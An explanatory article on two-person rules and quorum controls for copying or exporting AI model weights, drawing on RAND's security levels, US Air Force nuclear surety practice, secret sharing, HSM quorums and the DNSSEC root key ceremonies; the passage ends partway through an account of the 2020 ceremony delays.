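# Two-person rules and multi-party authorization for copying or exporting AI model weights

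## Model weights, copies, and why one person should not be able to authorize them

A two-person rule for AI model weights requires at least one other authorized person to agree before anyone at an AI developer copies a model's weights or sends them outside the company. The idea is much older than AI. By 1914, an American safe-deposit company had told a court that its boxes opened only with two keys, one held by the customer and one by the company, according to *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history from Sandia National Laboratories. In *Frontier Model Security* (2023), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed a two-person rule for every system involved in developing, training, hosting or deploying frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

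### Weights and what a thief gains

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, a little at a time, until the model produces the outputs its developer wants. The final numbers are the weights. They are stored in ordinary computer files, and a computer runs the model by combining the input with the weights in a fixed arrangement called the architecture. Someone who has the weights, knows the architecture and can rent enough chips can run the model.

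Someone who steals the weights also avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. RAND (2024), a US research organization, compared these costs in its report on securing model weights. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights.

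A developer that sells access to a model over the internet can watch the requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. It can do none of this with a stolen copy, which runs on the thief's own machines. It also cannot recall the copy, because the thief can easily duplicate the files and pass them on.

The example throughout is a 1-terabyte model. RAND noted in 2024 that some frontier models were already that large or larger. At two bytes per weight, a common format, 1 terabyte holds 500 billion weights. It fits on a portable drive and can be copied out over a 10-gigabit network line in a little over 13 minutes. A thief may not need all of it, because models still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight, which reduces the example to 250 gigabytes. RAND also warns that with some architectures a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It advises assuming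 that the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the files, which here means at most 100 gigabytes.

Even so, 100 gigabytes is a lot of data to move unnoticed, whereas an engineer can memorize an architecture. Many employees also need to know the architecture, while most work with a model does not require unrestricted read access to its weights. A strict rule therefore suits weights better than most of an AI developer's other secrets.

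### Using, reading, copying and exporting

Using a model means sending it inputs and receiving its outputs, as a customer does. Reading its weights means seeing the numbers themselves, and anyone who can do this has direct access. A copy is another full set of the weights on systems the developer controls, such as those in a new data center. An export is a transfer of the weights to systems the developer does not fully control, such as a customer's own servers.

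Being able to read a model's weights can be enough to copy them. RAND gives the example of seemingly harmless code that returns a single weight by its position. Anyone who runs it for every position ends up with the whole model. A rule about copying therefore offers little protection if many people can read the weights freely.

Authorized copies also add risk, because each one must be guarded. RAND lists backups, researchers' local copies and leftover files from training among the copies a security team may not know about. At Uber, attackers accessed database backups containing user data, which the company kept in a less secure environment than its main systems.

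When a developer exports weights, it loses even the ability to check. In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. By March 8, The Verge had reported that the weights had leaked online. A year later, RAND wrote that it knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited LLaMA and a leak that the chief executive of the French developer Mistral had confirmed. A second approver at Meta probably would not have changed anything, because Meta had already decided to share the weights and an internal approval rule could not restrain the people who received them. Whoever approves an export is in effect also deciding about later copies that the developer may never hear of.

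Access also differs in duration. An employee with standing access can reach the weights at any hour without asking. Under the design Anthropic describes, nobody has standing access to the most critical systems. An employee who needs access asks a coworker, states a business reason and gets access that automatically ends after a set time. The difference matters most when someone steals an account. With standing access, the thief can reach the weights during all 8,760 hours of the year. If the real employee needs only four two-hour windows that year, the thief can reach them for at most eight hours, unless the thief persuades a coworker to approve another window.

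### Two-person rule, two-party control, quorum

The terms *two-person rule*, *two-party control* and *multi-party authorization* overlap, and standards bodies do not use them consistently. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *two-person control* means that at least two authorized people keep the material under continuous surveillance and control. Each must know the security requirements and be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized step. This is the two-person rule in its full sense. Two-party control applies the rule to computer systems, where a request takes effect only after a second authorized party approves it. Multi-party authorization is the same mechanism with two or more approvals.

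The computer form is weaker in that a coworker who approves time-limited access may see only the request, whereas the glossary definition requires the second person to watch the work from beginning to end. If someone requests access to repair a slow server and then spends two hours copying weights, the coworker has approved a repair that never took place. Both arrangements go by the same name. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalog of safeguards, includes dual authorization, which requires only that two authorized people approve a command. The catalog's text, reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, also calls this "two-person control." Anyone who judges a developer's rule should ask whether the second person must watch the work or only approve it.

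Some designs come closer to the full sense. Pedersen describes ISE-T ("I See Everything Twice"), a system by the computer scientists Potter, Bellovin and Nieh. Two administrators each make the same change on separate clones of a system, and the change goes through only if the results match. When the researchers asked test users to plant a hidden way into the system, each user chose a different method, so ISE-T caught every attempt. But the users were not working together, and two administrators who had agreed on a method beforehand would have passed.

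A quorum, or M-of-N rule, generalizes the two-person rule by requiring agreement from any M members of a named group of N. Under a 3-of-5 rule, work can continue while two members are away, and two dishonest members cannot act without a third.

Separation of duties is a different safeguard that gives different steps to different people, so one engineer might prepare a transfer while another reviews the logs. NIST's example, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, is that the staff who administer access should not also administer audits. Each person still acts alone within their own step, and the arrangement does not require two people to agree that a copy should exist. Pedersen found that banks and IT departments often say "segregation of duties" or "separation of duties" when they mean two-person control, so the phrase in a company's policy does not show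 which safeguard the company has.

### What a second approval stops

The most obvious target of a two-person rule is an insider who acts alone. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, was such an insider, although his case concerned trade secrets and not weights. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than two thousand confidential pages to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, while making plans with technology companies in China. The pages described the chips, networking hardware and software of Google's AI supercomputers.

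A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge let the theft counts stand but threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). On September 1 Ding was sentenced to one year in prison less a day, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing the conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret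 theft*).

The case is good evidence that a trusted employee can take an AI developer's secrets for most of a year, but weaker evidence about weights. Even at a generous 100 kilobytes per page, two thousand pages come to 200 megabytes, one five-thousandth the size of the 1-terabyte model. Engineers also have to read design documents all day, so Google could hardly have required a second person to approve every file they opened. Copying a full set of weights is rare enough, and involves enough data, for such a requirement to be practical.

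An outsider who has stolen one employee's account is in much the same position as a lone insider, so a second approval stops both. It can also catch honest mistakes. RAND attributes a large part of insider risk to people who mean no harm. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, equal in size to 38 copies of the example model, because an access token covered more than its creator intended. A second person might have caught the error, but only by checking the token's scope carefully.

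A two-person rule fails when both people act together to break it, willingly or under coercion. Pedersen opens with two robberies in which the criminals used the rule to work out whom to threaten, then coerced both keyholders. At the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow in 1983, an employee told the robbers which two guards held the keys and the parts of the vault combination, and the robbers poured liquid accelerant over the guards until they gave in. At the Northern Bank in Belfast in 2004, the gang threatened the families of two officials who had keys to the vault and left with £26.5 million.

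Software flaws can also defeat the rule. The number of approvers makes no difference if a bug lets someone skip the approval step, or if someone can reach the files without using the normal tools. Nor does it matter when an intruder takes over a server that already holds the weights, because the intruder never files a request that approvers could refuse.

### RAND's five security levels

The value of a second approval therefore depends on which attacker a developer is defending against, and RAND built its report around that question. Its researchers interviewed 31 experts according to the report's conclusion, or 32 (including 14 staff members of frontier AI companies) according to its methods chapter. They used these interviews and published sources to compile 38 ways to get at weights, or attack vectors, ranging from guessing passwords to bribery and military takeover. They found records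 of real attacks for most of these vectors. The experts then helped score how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, and the researchers defined one security level for each class.

| Level | Attackers the system should be able to withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
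| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

Each security level includes the safeguards of the levels below it. Most safeguards first appear at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack they counter. RAND offers the levels as a rough guide, not a standard. The scores are approximate averages, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors. Experts agreed strongly about weak attackers and the first two levels, but their agreement declined toward SL4 and SL5. In 2024, RAND judged that no one could yet reach SL5.

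RAND first counts insiders as a threat at SL3. It leaves them out of SL2, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level, so a developer can fully meet SL2 and still have no defense against a single dishonest employee. SL3 therefore introduces multi-party authorization and requires several people to approve each full copy of the weights. The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a serious danger but disagreed sharply over how few people should have access to the weights.

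## The two-person rule for nuclear weapons and what carries over to weights

The US Air Force has published its two-person rule for nuclear weapons in enough detail for an AI developer to go through it requirement by requirement. The core of the rule takes up a few pages of the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), or Air Force Instruction 91-104. *Surety* is the military's word for safety, security and control together. In 2020 the Air Force replaced that instruction with part of a longer one, the Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), amended in 2022. Most of the rule stayed the same, but its stated purpose changed from making sure that a lone individual could not perform an unauthorized procedure on a weapon to the more modest aim of trying to "minimize and detect" opportunities to do so. The Air Force's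 rule carries out Department of Defense rules, which the Air Force listed as current in the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026).

The rule applies inside *no-lone zones*, where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. Both must act immediately to stop a wrong act, and the rule applies to them until other authorized people relieve them or they have secured the weapon. For weights, the equivalent zone is every system on which someone could read them: the main storage, the backups, the servers that run the model and the machines on which engineers debug a training run. If a developer applies the rule only to the main storage, one person acting alone could still read the weights on the other systems.

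### Who may be one of the two

Under the Department of the Air Force's current instruction, two people qualify as a team only if a commander has authorized each of them. A supervisor must also verify that each person holds a reliability certification, knows the surety requirements of the task, can promptly detect an incorrect act, has completed the training, and has the task as an assigned duty.

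The certification comes from the Personnel Reliability Program. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) lists dependability, emotional stability, sound judgment and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty" among the program's criteria. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) requires continuous screening. Certifying officials observe members frequently, and members must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. They also agree to let officials review their medical, police, employment and credit records. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) adds a drug test every calendar year for certified military staff.

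A private company can copy only some of this. Employment and privacy laws limit what an employer may ask about health or debt, and many engineers would refuse a job on those terms. It is more realistic to run background checks on approvers before they start and at intervals afterward. A company could also copy the Department of Defense's distinction between suspension and decertification. A certifying official can suspend a member without anyone else's approval, which takes the person off nuclear duties without starting a case against them. Decertification also needs a reviewing official's approval. Managers will put off acting if their only option is an accusation, so a developer could let a security manager pause someone's approval rights within minutes, with no suggestion of guilt, for instance when a laptop goes missing or the person has resigned.

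The requirement to detect a wrong act promptly is probably the easiest for developers to neglect. Suppose an engineer asks to copy the weights to a new data center, using a command that contains a destination address. An approver, however senior, must be able to see that address and tell whether it belongs to the developer. A vice president who sees only the request's title and a button on a phone does not qualify.

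The Department of the Air Force supports the requirement with instructor-led training, which staff repeat every 15 months. The training ends with a closed-book test of at least 20 questions, on which staff must score at least 80 percent. Anyone who fails must take remedial training and pass a different test before performing nuclear duties. A developer could give its approvers a similar test of sample requests, including some they should reject.

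Two people who hold only interim certification, a provisional status, may not form a team. The equivalent rule for weights would require a new approver on probation to pair with an established one, which approval software can enforce.

### Opportunity is enough for a violation

The U.S. Air Force counts it as a violation when a lone person in a no-lone zone has had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, whether or not they touched it. Briefly losing sight of someone is therefore not a violation if that person could not have done anything wrong. When more than two people are present, one of them may use a lavatory unobserved if the lavatory gives no access to the weapon and the others know where the person is and why.

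For a developer, this means auditors have to examine who could have read the weights as well as who did. Suppose a configuration error let one engineer read the weights without approval from Tuesday to Thursday. That is a violation even if the engineer was on vacation and never noticed, and even if the log shows no unapproved reads.

The faster the connection, the shorter the lapse a thief needs to take a model. The cautious figure for the 1-terabyte example, following RAND's advice, was 100 gigabytes, which takes 80 seconds to transfer at 10 gigabits per second. A two-minute lapse at that speed is long enough to take the model. On a connection capped at 10 megabits per second, the same transfer takes about 22 hours, and a one-hour lapse exposes at most 4.5 gigabytes. But a thief can still collect a model in pieces over many short lapses.

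### Gatekeepers, escorts and allies

The two-person rule also binds the people who control entry to a no-lone zone, and they may not form a team with anyone inside. Otherwise a guard could admit a lone colleague and count as the second person while standing at the door. For weights, the gatekeepers are the staff who administer the approval system. They can add approvers, lower the number of approvals required or grant permissions directly, so they should not also be approvers. An administrator who was also an approver could create an account under an invented name, file a request from it and approve that request. Since the rule binds gatekeepers too, any change to the approval system should also require two people.

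Someone who does not qualify for a two-person team may enter only for a specific task, escorted by two qualified people. In 2013 the U.S. Air Force wrote that escorts "should" be capable of detecting incorrect acts, and in 2020 it changed the word to "must." AI developers have similar visitors, such as a cloud provider's technician who replaces a drive or a contractor who tunes the software that runs the model. A guard who could not tell a disk test from a disk copy would not meet the Air Force's standard for escorting that technician.

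At allied bases, foreign nationals may serve on a team if their country runs an equivalent reliability program. Where only an allied pilot has the authority to vouch for people entering, the Department of the Air Force requires an American custodian to be present at all times. A developer that exports weights to a partner's data center could similarly ask that partner staff pass equivalent screening and that one of the developer's own approvers authorize every further copy. The protection would be weaker than at an air base because the partner controls the machines and could bypass the approval step.

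### Seals, locks and logs

Where no team is watching, the Air Force relies on seals and locks. If a wire seal with a serial number is broken, someone may have moved a switch or opened a cover. In one approved storage method, critical components sit in a vault behind two padlocks that no single person can open, or behind a lock that needs two separate combinations.

The closest equivalent to a seal for a file is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a computer calculates from the file's contents. It is a poor substitute because it can reveal alteration but not theft. Changing a single weight changes the hash, but copying the file does not. Detecting theft requires logs of every read and every large transfer, and the Department of the Air Force's rules for seals adapt well to these logs.

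| Air Force rule for seals | Counterpart for logs of access to weights |
|---|---|
| People who do not install the seals store and account for them | People who can neither read the weights nor approve requests keep the logs |
| Only two-person teams install seals and verify that they remain intact | Turning off a log, or changing what it records, takes two people |
| After finding a broken seal, staff keep control of the system, investigate, and reseal only once they are sure of its integrity | After finding a gap in the logs, staff halt copies and exports until they can explain it |
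| Training seals must be easy to tell from operational ones | Entries from drills carry a label, so that no one can pass off a real copy as a drill |

Detectors in the vaults must cover every opening larger than 96 square inches and report to a remote post staffed around the clock. For weights, the equivalent of an opening's size is a network path's bandwidth. A path that carries a little over 9 megabits per second can leak 100 gigabytes in a day, so a developer that puts alarms only on its fastest lines leaves many usable paths unmonitored.

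### When the military permits a deviation

The Air Force permits deviations when the safety rules for a particular weapon system authorize them, or when an emergency immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon. A war exercise does not count as an emergency. Even in a real emergency, the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires American forces to retain custody of a weapon until they receive a valid order to transfer it to allied forces, and prohibits anyone from using a weapon without an authenticated order.

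By the same reasoning, a product deadline would not justify emergency access to weights. Emergency access might let one engineer restore a failed service at night, but it should never allow an export, because the developer cannot undo one.

In another deviation from the two-person rule, the Department of the Air Force lets one qualified person monitor the door during maintenance at a missile launch control center, once staff have removed all critical components. Two combination locks secure the entrance, and no team member may know both combinations. AI developers could similarly remove the weights from a server before a repair. Once engineers confirm that none remain, the repair no longer needs two people.

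### Few people, and nobody who knows the way around

The Department of Defense also requires that the number of people who perform operations on nuclear weapon systems stay at the minimum the work allows. This supports the two-person rule because any two qualified people could conspire. Ten people form 45 possible pairs, and fifty form 1,225. If an AI developer requires a second approval to copy or export weights but lets hundreds of people give it, an insider can't act alone but can easily find an accomplice.

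People with access to Sigma 14 information may not serve on a two-person team that could gain access to a nuclear weapon. Sigma 14 is a US Department of Energy category that covers how someone could deliberately set off a nuclear weapon without authorization, including ways to bypass its protections. The ban took effect six months after the Department of Defense issued *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013). The department's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) keeps the ban and also requires the armed services to track everyone who has received access to Sigma 14 information.

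The documents do not explain the ban, but one likely reason is that a partner can stop only a wrong act that they recognize, and someone who has studied the weaknesses may know one that looks harmless. At an AI developer, the equivalent group includes the testers who attack the approval system and anyone who reads their reports of unfixed flaws. None of them should approve requests or carry out copies. This will be awkward at a small company, where the person who understands the approval system best is often the obvious choice as approver. The problem is less severe with software, because knowledge of a particular flaw is much less useful once engineers have fixed it.

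### Where the comparison fails

If someone steals a nuclear weapon, an inspector can see that it is missing. Someone who copies a file of model weights leaves the original in place, with the same size and hash. Any trace of the copying is in the logs, which an intruder with enough privileges may be able to avoid or erase.

The military rule also depends on physical presence. The Department of Defense defines access as being close enough to a weapon to tamper with it or damage it, and at that distance a second person can see what is happening and intervene. A thief with a stolen account can read weights from another continent with nobody nearby. The department has started to account for remote attackers in its own systems. In 2013 the last of its four surety standards required only adequate security for nuclear weapons, but in 2024 the department rewrote it to cover unauthorized access or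 actions "by physical or digital means."

Daily work at an AI developer differs even more from that of a nuclear crew. Crews must perform nuclear surety procedures exactly as written, so the second person can compare each step with a checklist. At an AI developer, servers read the weights all day to answer customers' requests, and researchers load a model, change it and save the result, often without knowing what they will try next. Two people can watch an export, which is rare and can follow a script, but they cannot watch all of this other activity. For that, a developer has to rely on systems that let people use a model without being able to read its weights.

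The armed forces can also punish people for breaking the rule, even if no harm follows. Under the U.S. Air Force's 2013 instruction, a service member who ignored its mandatory provisions violated military law. A company can discipline or dismiss two engineers who skip the second approval, but it has little other recourse unless they also steal something.

### Minot and Malmstrom

In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber, believing they were unarmed. The bomber's crew flew them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. About 36 hours passed before anyone realized that the warheads had left storage, which shows that even a missing nuclear weapon goes unnoticed until someone checks.

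Several groups handled the missiles, and people in more than one of them skipped checks that would have revealed the warheads. The Air Force's investigation blamed an erosion of handling standards at both bases. Far more than two people took part, but the extra people added little protection because they habitually assumed that someone else had already looked. A certified pair can stay together throughout an operation and still load the wrong missile if neither of them inspects the warhead. Similarly, two engineers might approve the export of what they believe is a small test model, but send out the full model under the test model's name because neither compared the file's hash with the developer's records.

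The Air Force revised its handling instruction in January 2008. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force wanted one person to serve as both the officer accountable for munitions and the weapons custodian, and it prohibited bases from mixing nuclear and nonnuclear munitions. The first change makes it clear who answers for the inventory, and the second makes the mistake harder to commit, without adding another checker. Similarly, a developer would get more protection against a mix-up by storing test models apart from full models than by adding a third approver with the same habits as the first two.

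In January 2014 the Air Force announced that it had taken 34 missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana off duty over cheating on a monthly proficiency exam. Some had received answers by text message, and others had known about the cheating and kept quiet. The number of officers under suspicion later rose to about 90. Air Force leaders attributed the cheating partly to commanders who treated perfect scores as a condition for promotion, which gave even officers who would have passed a reason to cheat.

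Launch officers work in crews of two, are individually certified as reliable, and must report one another's lapses. Individual screening gave little warning when sharing exam answers became normal within a group of officers, and investigators discovered the cheating only because they were looking into illegal drugs. The case is weak evidence that such pairs would conspire, since nobody misused a missile and officers who cheated on an exam might still have refused to help with an unauthorized launch. It is much stronger evidence against relying on colleagues to report each other. Engineers who work closely together can likewise come to see a quick approval as a courtesy and a report to security as a betrayal, which is one reason to choose approvers from outside the requester's team.

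## How hardware security modules and key ceremonies enforce a quorum

The Air Force relies on two people in a room to stop each other, but a developer can use encryption to make a quorum technically necessary. If the developer encrypts the stored files of the 1-terabyte example model, anyone who copies them also needs the decryption key to use them. Under AES-256, a widely used cipher, that key is only 32 bytes long, so a group can share control of it in ways that would be impractical for a terabyte that servers read all day.

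One way to enforce a quorum is to split the key among N people so that any M of them can rebuild it. Another is to keep the key whole inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them internally, and require M approvals before the device uses it. A third is to split the key but have M people compute with their pieces separately, so that the whole key never exists in one place.

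### Splitting a key

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only if at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's arithmetic scheme instead gives each scientist a single number no longer than the secret.

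The method works because it takes two points to determine a straight line. For a 2-of-3 quorum, the secret is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each of the three people receives a different point elsewhere on the line. A larger quorum of M people uses a polynomial curve of degree M − 1, which takes M points to determine.

Suppose the secret is 11 and all arithmetic is modulo 17, meaning that only the remainder after division by 17 counts. The person who deals out the shares picks a random slope, here 5, which gives the line f(x) = 11 + 5x. The shares are:

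- f(1) = 16
- f(2) = 21, which leaves 4
- f(3) = 26, which leaves 9

The second and third holders can now recover the secret. Their shares rise from 4 to 9 in one step, so the slope is 5. Going back two steps from 4 gives 4 − 10 = −6, and adding 17 gives 11. The first and second holders get the same answer. Their slope is 4 − 16 = −12, which becomes 5 after adding 17, and going back one step from 16 gives 16 − 5 = 11.

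From this share alone, the first holder knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 16, modulo 17. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 16. If the secret were 1, the slope would be 15, and so on. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so the share does not make any secret more likely than another.

Small departures from the recipe can leak information about the secret. If a programmer excludes a slope of 0 because it would make every share equal the secret, the first holder, whose share is 16, can conclude that the secret is not 16. If the scheme uses positive whole numbers without a modulus, the same share shows that the secret is below 16. For a real 32-byte key, the modulus is a prime number larger than any possible key.

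The dealer can also replace the shares without changing the secret, by drawing a new line through the same starting point. With f(x) = 11 + 2x, the new shares are 13, 15 and 0. A thief who stole the first holder's old share (16) and later the second holder's new one (15) would calculate a secret of 0 instead of 11. Shamir recommended changing the shares frequently in this way. This helps only if the holders destroy their old shares, because any two of those still give 11.

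The weak point is when people put the key back together. Shamir imagined a company whose executives each carry a magnetic card with one share. Any three cards let a machine build a temporary copy of the key, sign a check and destroy the copy. Anyone who has tampered with that machine can keep the copy and use it without the executives. The computer that split the key into shares is exposed in the same way, because it held the whole key.

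A dishonest holder can also exploit the meeting by submitting a false share. If the second holder submits 5 instead of the true share, 4, the first two holders calculate 10, and only the cheat knows to add 1 to get the correct secret, 11. The basic method does not detect the false share, so practical systems add a way to check each share.

### Letting an HSM count

An HSM can reduce the danger by reassembling the secret internally. Thales' *MofN Secret Sharing (quorum or multi-person access control)* describes Luna HSMs that split an access secret among up to 16 physical keys and later read them one by one, rejecting any piece that belongs to a different secret or has already been presented. When officers use the pieces to unlock a role, they rebuild a credential for the device, while the cryptographic key stays inside it. A thief who captured the credential would still have to reach the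 HSM. Thales warns that requiring many pieces (a large M) can make logins slow enough to time out.

Other HSMs count digital signatures instead of splitting a secret. HSMs from Securosys, a Swiss manufacturer, store a public key for each approver, who keeps the matching private key. In a procedure from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, an officer who wants to perform a protected operation sends the other officers a token, a small file that represents the request, and each signs it with their private key. The requester then submits the signatures to the HSM, which allows the operation if enough are valid. The approvers don't have to be in the same room or sign at the same time.

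Buyers have to check which operations the quorum covers. For CloudHSM, AWS lists signing, sharing a key, changing its attributes, and wrapping or unwrapping it, but not ordinary decryption. Wrapping means encrypting one key under another so that it can leave the device. A developer that wanted two people to approve every decryption of its weights would need a different product or design, such as storing the weights' key in wrapped form and requiring the quorum to unwrap it. Securosys' *Glossary* lists decryption and describes support for several groups, each with its own quorum, so a developer could require two approvals from research and one from security.

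Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview* describes a quorum for administering a customer's HSMs, not for each use of a key. Customers create the approvers' keys outside Google's systems, so Google never has them. Administrative operations need approval from M of the N approvers. Google Cloud requires M to be at least 2 and at most N − 1, so the others can still form a quorum if one person loses a key.

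An HSM counts approval keys but cannot identify who is using them, so one engineer who controls two keys can satisfy a 2-of-3 rule alone. AWS customers can guard against invented approvers by also requiring a quorum to create users or change the quorum. An approver with an infected laptop may also sign a different request from the one on the screen. After releasing a decrypted file or key, the HSM cannot stop the recipient from copying it.

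### Computing without rebuilding the key

In a threshold signature scheme, each holder uses their share to produce part of a signature, and a computer combines the parts. Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg proposed one such scheme, FROST, in 2020, and the Internet Research Task Force published a specification for it in 2024.

With the earlier shares, the first two holders could recover the secret by doubling the first share and subtracting the second, since 2 × 16 − 4 = 28, which leaves 11 when divided by 17. Suppose that signing a message requires twice the secret, or 22, which leaves 5. The first holder calculates 2 × 2 × 16 = 64, which leaves 13, and the second calculates −2 × 4 = −8, which leaves 9. Those results add up to 22, which again leaves 5. Neither holder has told the other a share, and nobody has calculated the secret, 11.

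Anyone who saw the 13 could calculate the first holder's share, so each holder adds a random number, called a mask, to their result before sending it. If the first adds 1 and the second adds 6, they send 14 and 15. These sum to 29, which leaves 12 when divided by 17. That is the right answer plus the combined mask of 7. The finished signature contains the masked sum and a public value derived from the masks, which let anyone verify it. FROST requires the holders to commit to their masks beforehand so that nobody can choose one after seeing the others.

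If the holders also generate their shares jointly, there is no dealer to attack. An intruder then has to break into M devices, though one software flaw may be enough if they all run the same program. FROST produces an ordinary-looking signature that does not reveal which holders took part, so an investigator has to rely on separate logs.

Weights need to be decrypted, and similar threshold methods exist for this. The holders can decrypt the weights without assembling their long-term key, but one machine ends up with the complete decrypted file or a complete key that opens it.

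### Signing the internet's root key, step by step

The best-documented quorum of this kind protects the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into numeric addresses. An extension, DNSSEC, adds digital signatures so that computers can check whether an answer is genuine. The chain of signatures leads to one root key, which IANA manages. IANA is part of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names and numbers. A company, Verisign, signs the root zone day to day with its own shorter-lived keys, and IANA signs those keys with the root key.

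IANA usually holds a root key signing key (KSK) ceremony four times a year, at a facility in El Segundo, California, or one in Culpeper, Virginia, according to its *Root KSK Ceremonies*. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), three of seven *crypto officers* must take part before the HSM will use the key. The officers are volunteers from the internet's technical community and must not be affiliated with ICANN or Verisign. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) requires at least nine people for a signing.

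| Role | Minimum | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | 1 | Leads the group through the script |
| Internal witness | 2 | Observe and attest that the group followed the script |
| Safe controller | 2 | Each opens one of the two safes |
| Crypto officer | 3 | Supply the credentials that activate the HSM |
| System administrator | 1 | Fixes equipment that fails |

The ceremony runs as follows.

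1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends IANA a file with the public keys for the next quarter, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains. IANA staff calculate the file's hash and confirm it with Verisign through a separate channel, such as a phone call. They also write the script.
2. The administrator and an internal witness enter the ceremony room together, since neither may be there alone, and staff escort the crypto officers in.
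3. One safe controller opens the safe that contains the HSM, and the other opens the safe that contains the officers' credentials. Each officer's credentials are in a separate deposit box, which opens only with the officer's key and a guard key that the administrator holds. This is the two-key arrangement of the 1914 safe-deposit company.
4. Three officers' cards go into the HSM, one after another, and the officers stay for as long as the device is active.
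5. The group loads Verisign's file from a portable drive. A Verisign representative whom the participants know reads out the hash, in person or over a loudspeaker, or the software checks that the file follows from the previous one.
6. The HSM signs the keys. Staff export the signatures and deactivate the device.
7. Before anyone leaves, the group seals the HSM and cards in signed, tamper-evident bags and returns them to the safes.

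Where the cards need a PIN, IANA sets it to 11223344 for every officer and publishes it, so the PIN adds no secrecy. The protection comes from the boxes, the safes and the people. Who gives the approvals matters more here than how many there are, because ICANN's employees can open the room and both safes but cannot normally activate the HSM without three outsiders.

IANA publishes almost everything afterward. For the ceremony of August 12, 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the script before and after the participants annotated it, footage from three audit cameras, the logs of the signing computer and the HSM, and the operating system that the computer ran. Anyone can compare the ceremony with the plan. Departures from the script are common. A crypto officer writing for LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, said that ceremony 57, in April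 2025, was the first in two years without one. Under the procedure, each departure counts as an incident, and the administrator decides what to do after consulting the internal witness.

At the August 2026 ceremony, the staff signed several alternative sets of keys so that IANA could undo its upcoming replacement of the root key if the change failed. The new key began signing on October 11, and IANA plans to revoke the old one on January 11, 2027 (JPRS, *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表*, 2026). According to ICANN, new HSMs had made the replacement necessary. A developer that locks its keys in one manufacturer's hardware can expect similar work when it changes equipment.

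For disaster recovery, IANA keeps encrypted backups of the root key and splits the key that decrypts them into seven shares, any five of which are enough. Seven other outsiders hold these shares and must prove once a year that they still have them. Five of them with a stolen backup might be able to rebuild the root key away from the facility's cameras, so the backups need protection as strong as the HSM's. If couriers lose track of a new key's backup on its way to a facility, IANA must treat that key as compromised and may not use it.

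### The stuck safe and the pandemic

On February 11, 2020, the day before ceremony 40, a safe in El Segundo would not open. Kim Davies, who ran IANA's operations at the time, recounted in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* that the combination was right but the bolt did not move. IANA had always kept the following day free as a reserve and had never needed it. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours while IANA staff took turns guarding the room. The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020) called it the first delay in ten years. The safe was open by February 15, and IANA arranged to begin the ceremony within hours (Davies (2020), in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*). Plenty of approvers had been available throughout, but they couldn't reach the device.

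Two months later, the equipment worked but the officers could not travel. Domain Incite reported that DNSSEC checks would begin to fail in July if no ceremony took place. IANA considered using the officers' credentials in their absence. In a March mailing list reply to Davies, Sergey Myasoedov warned that this would "shatter confidence" in the whole model of using outside officers.

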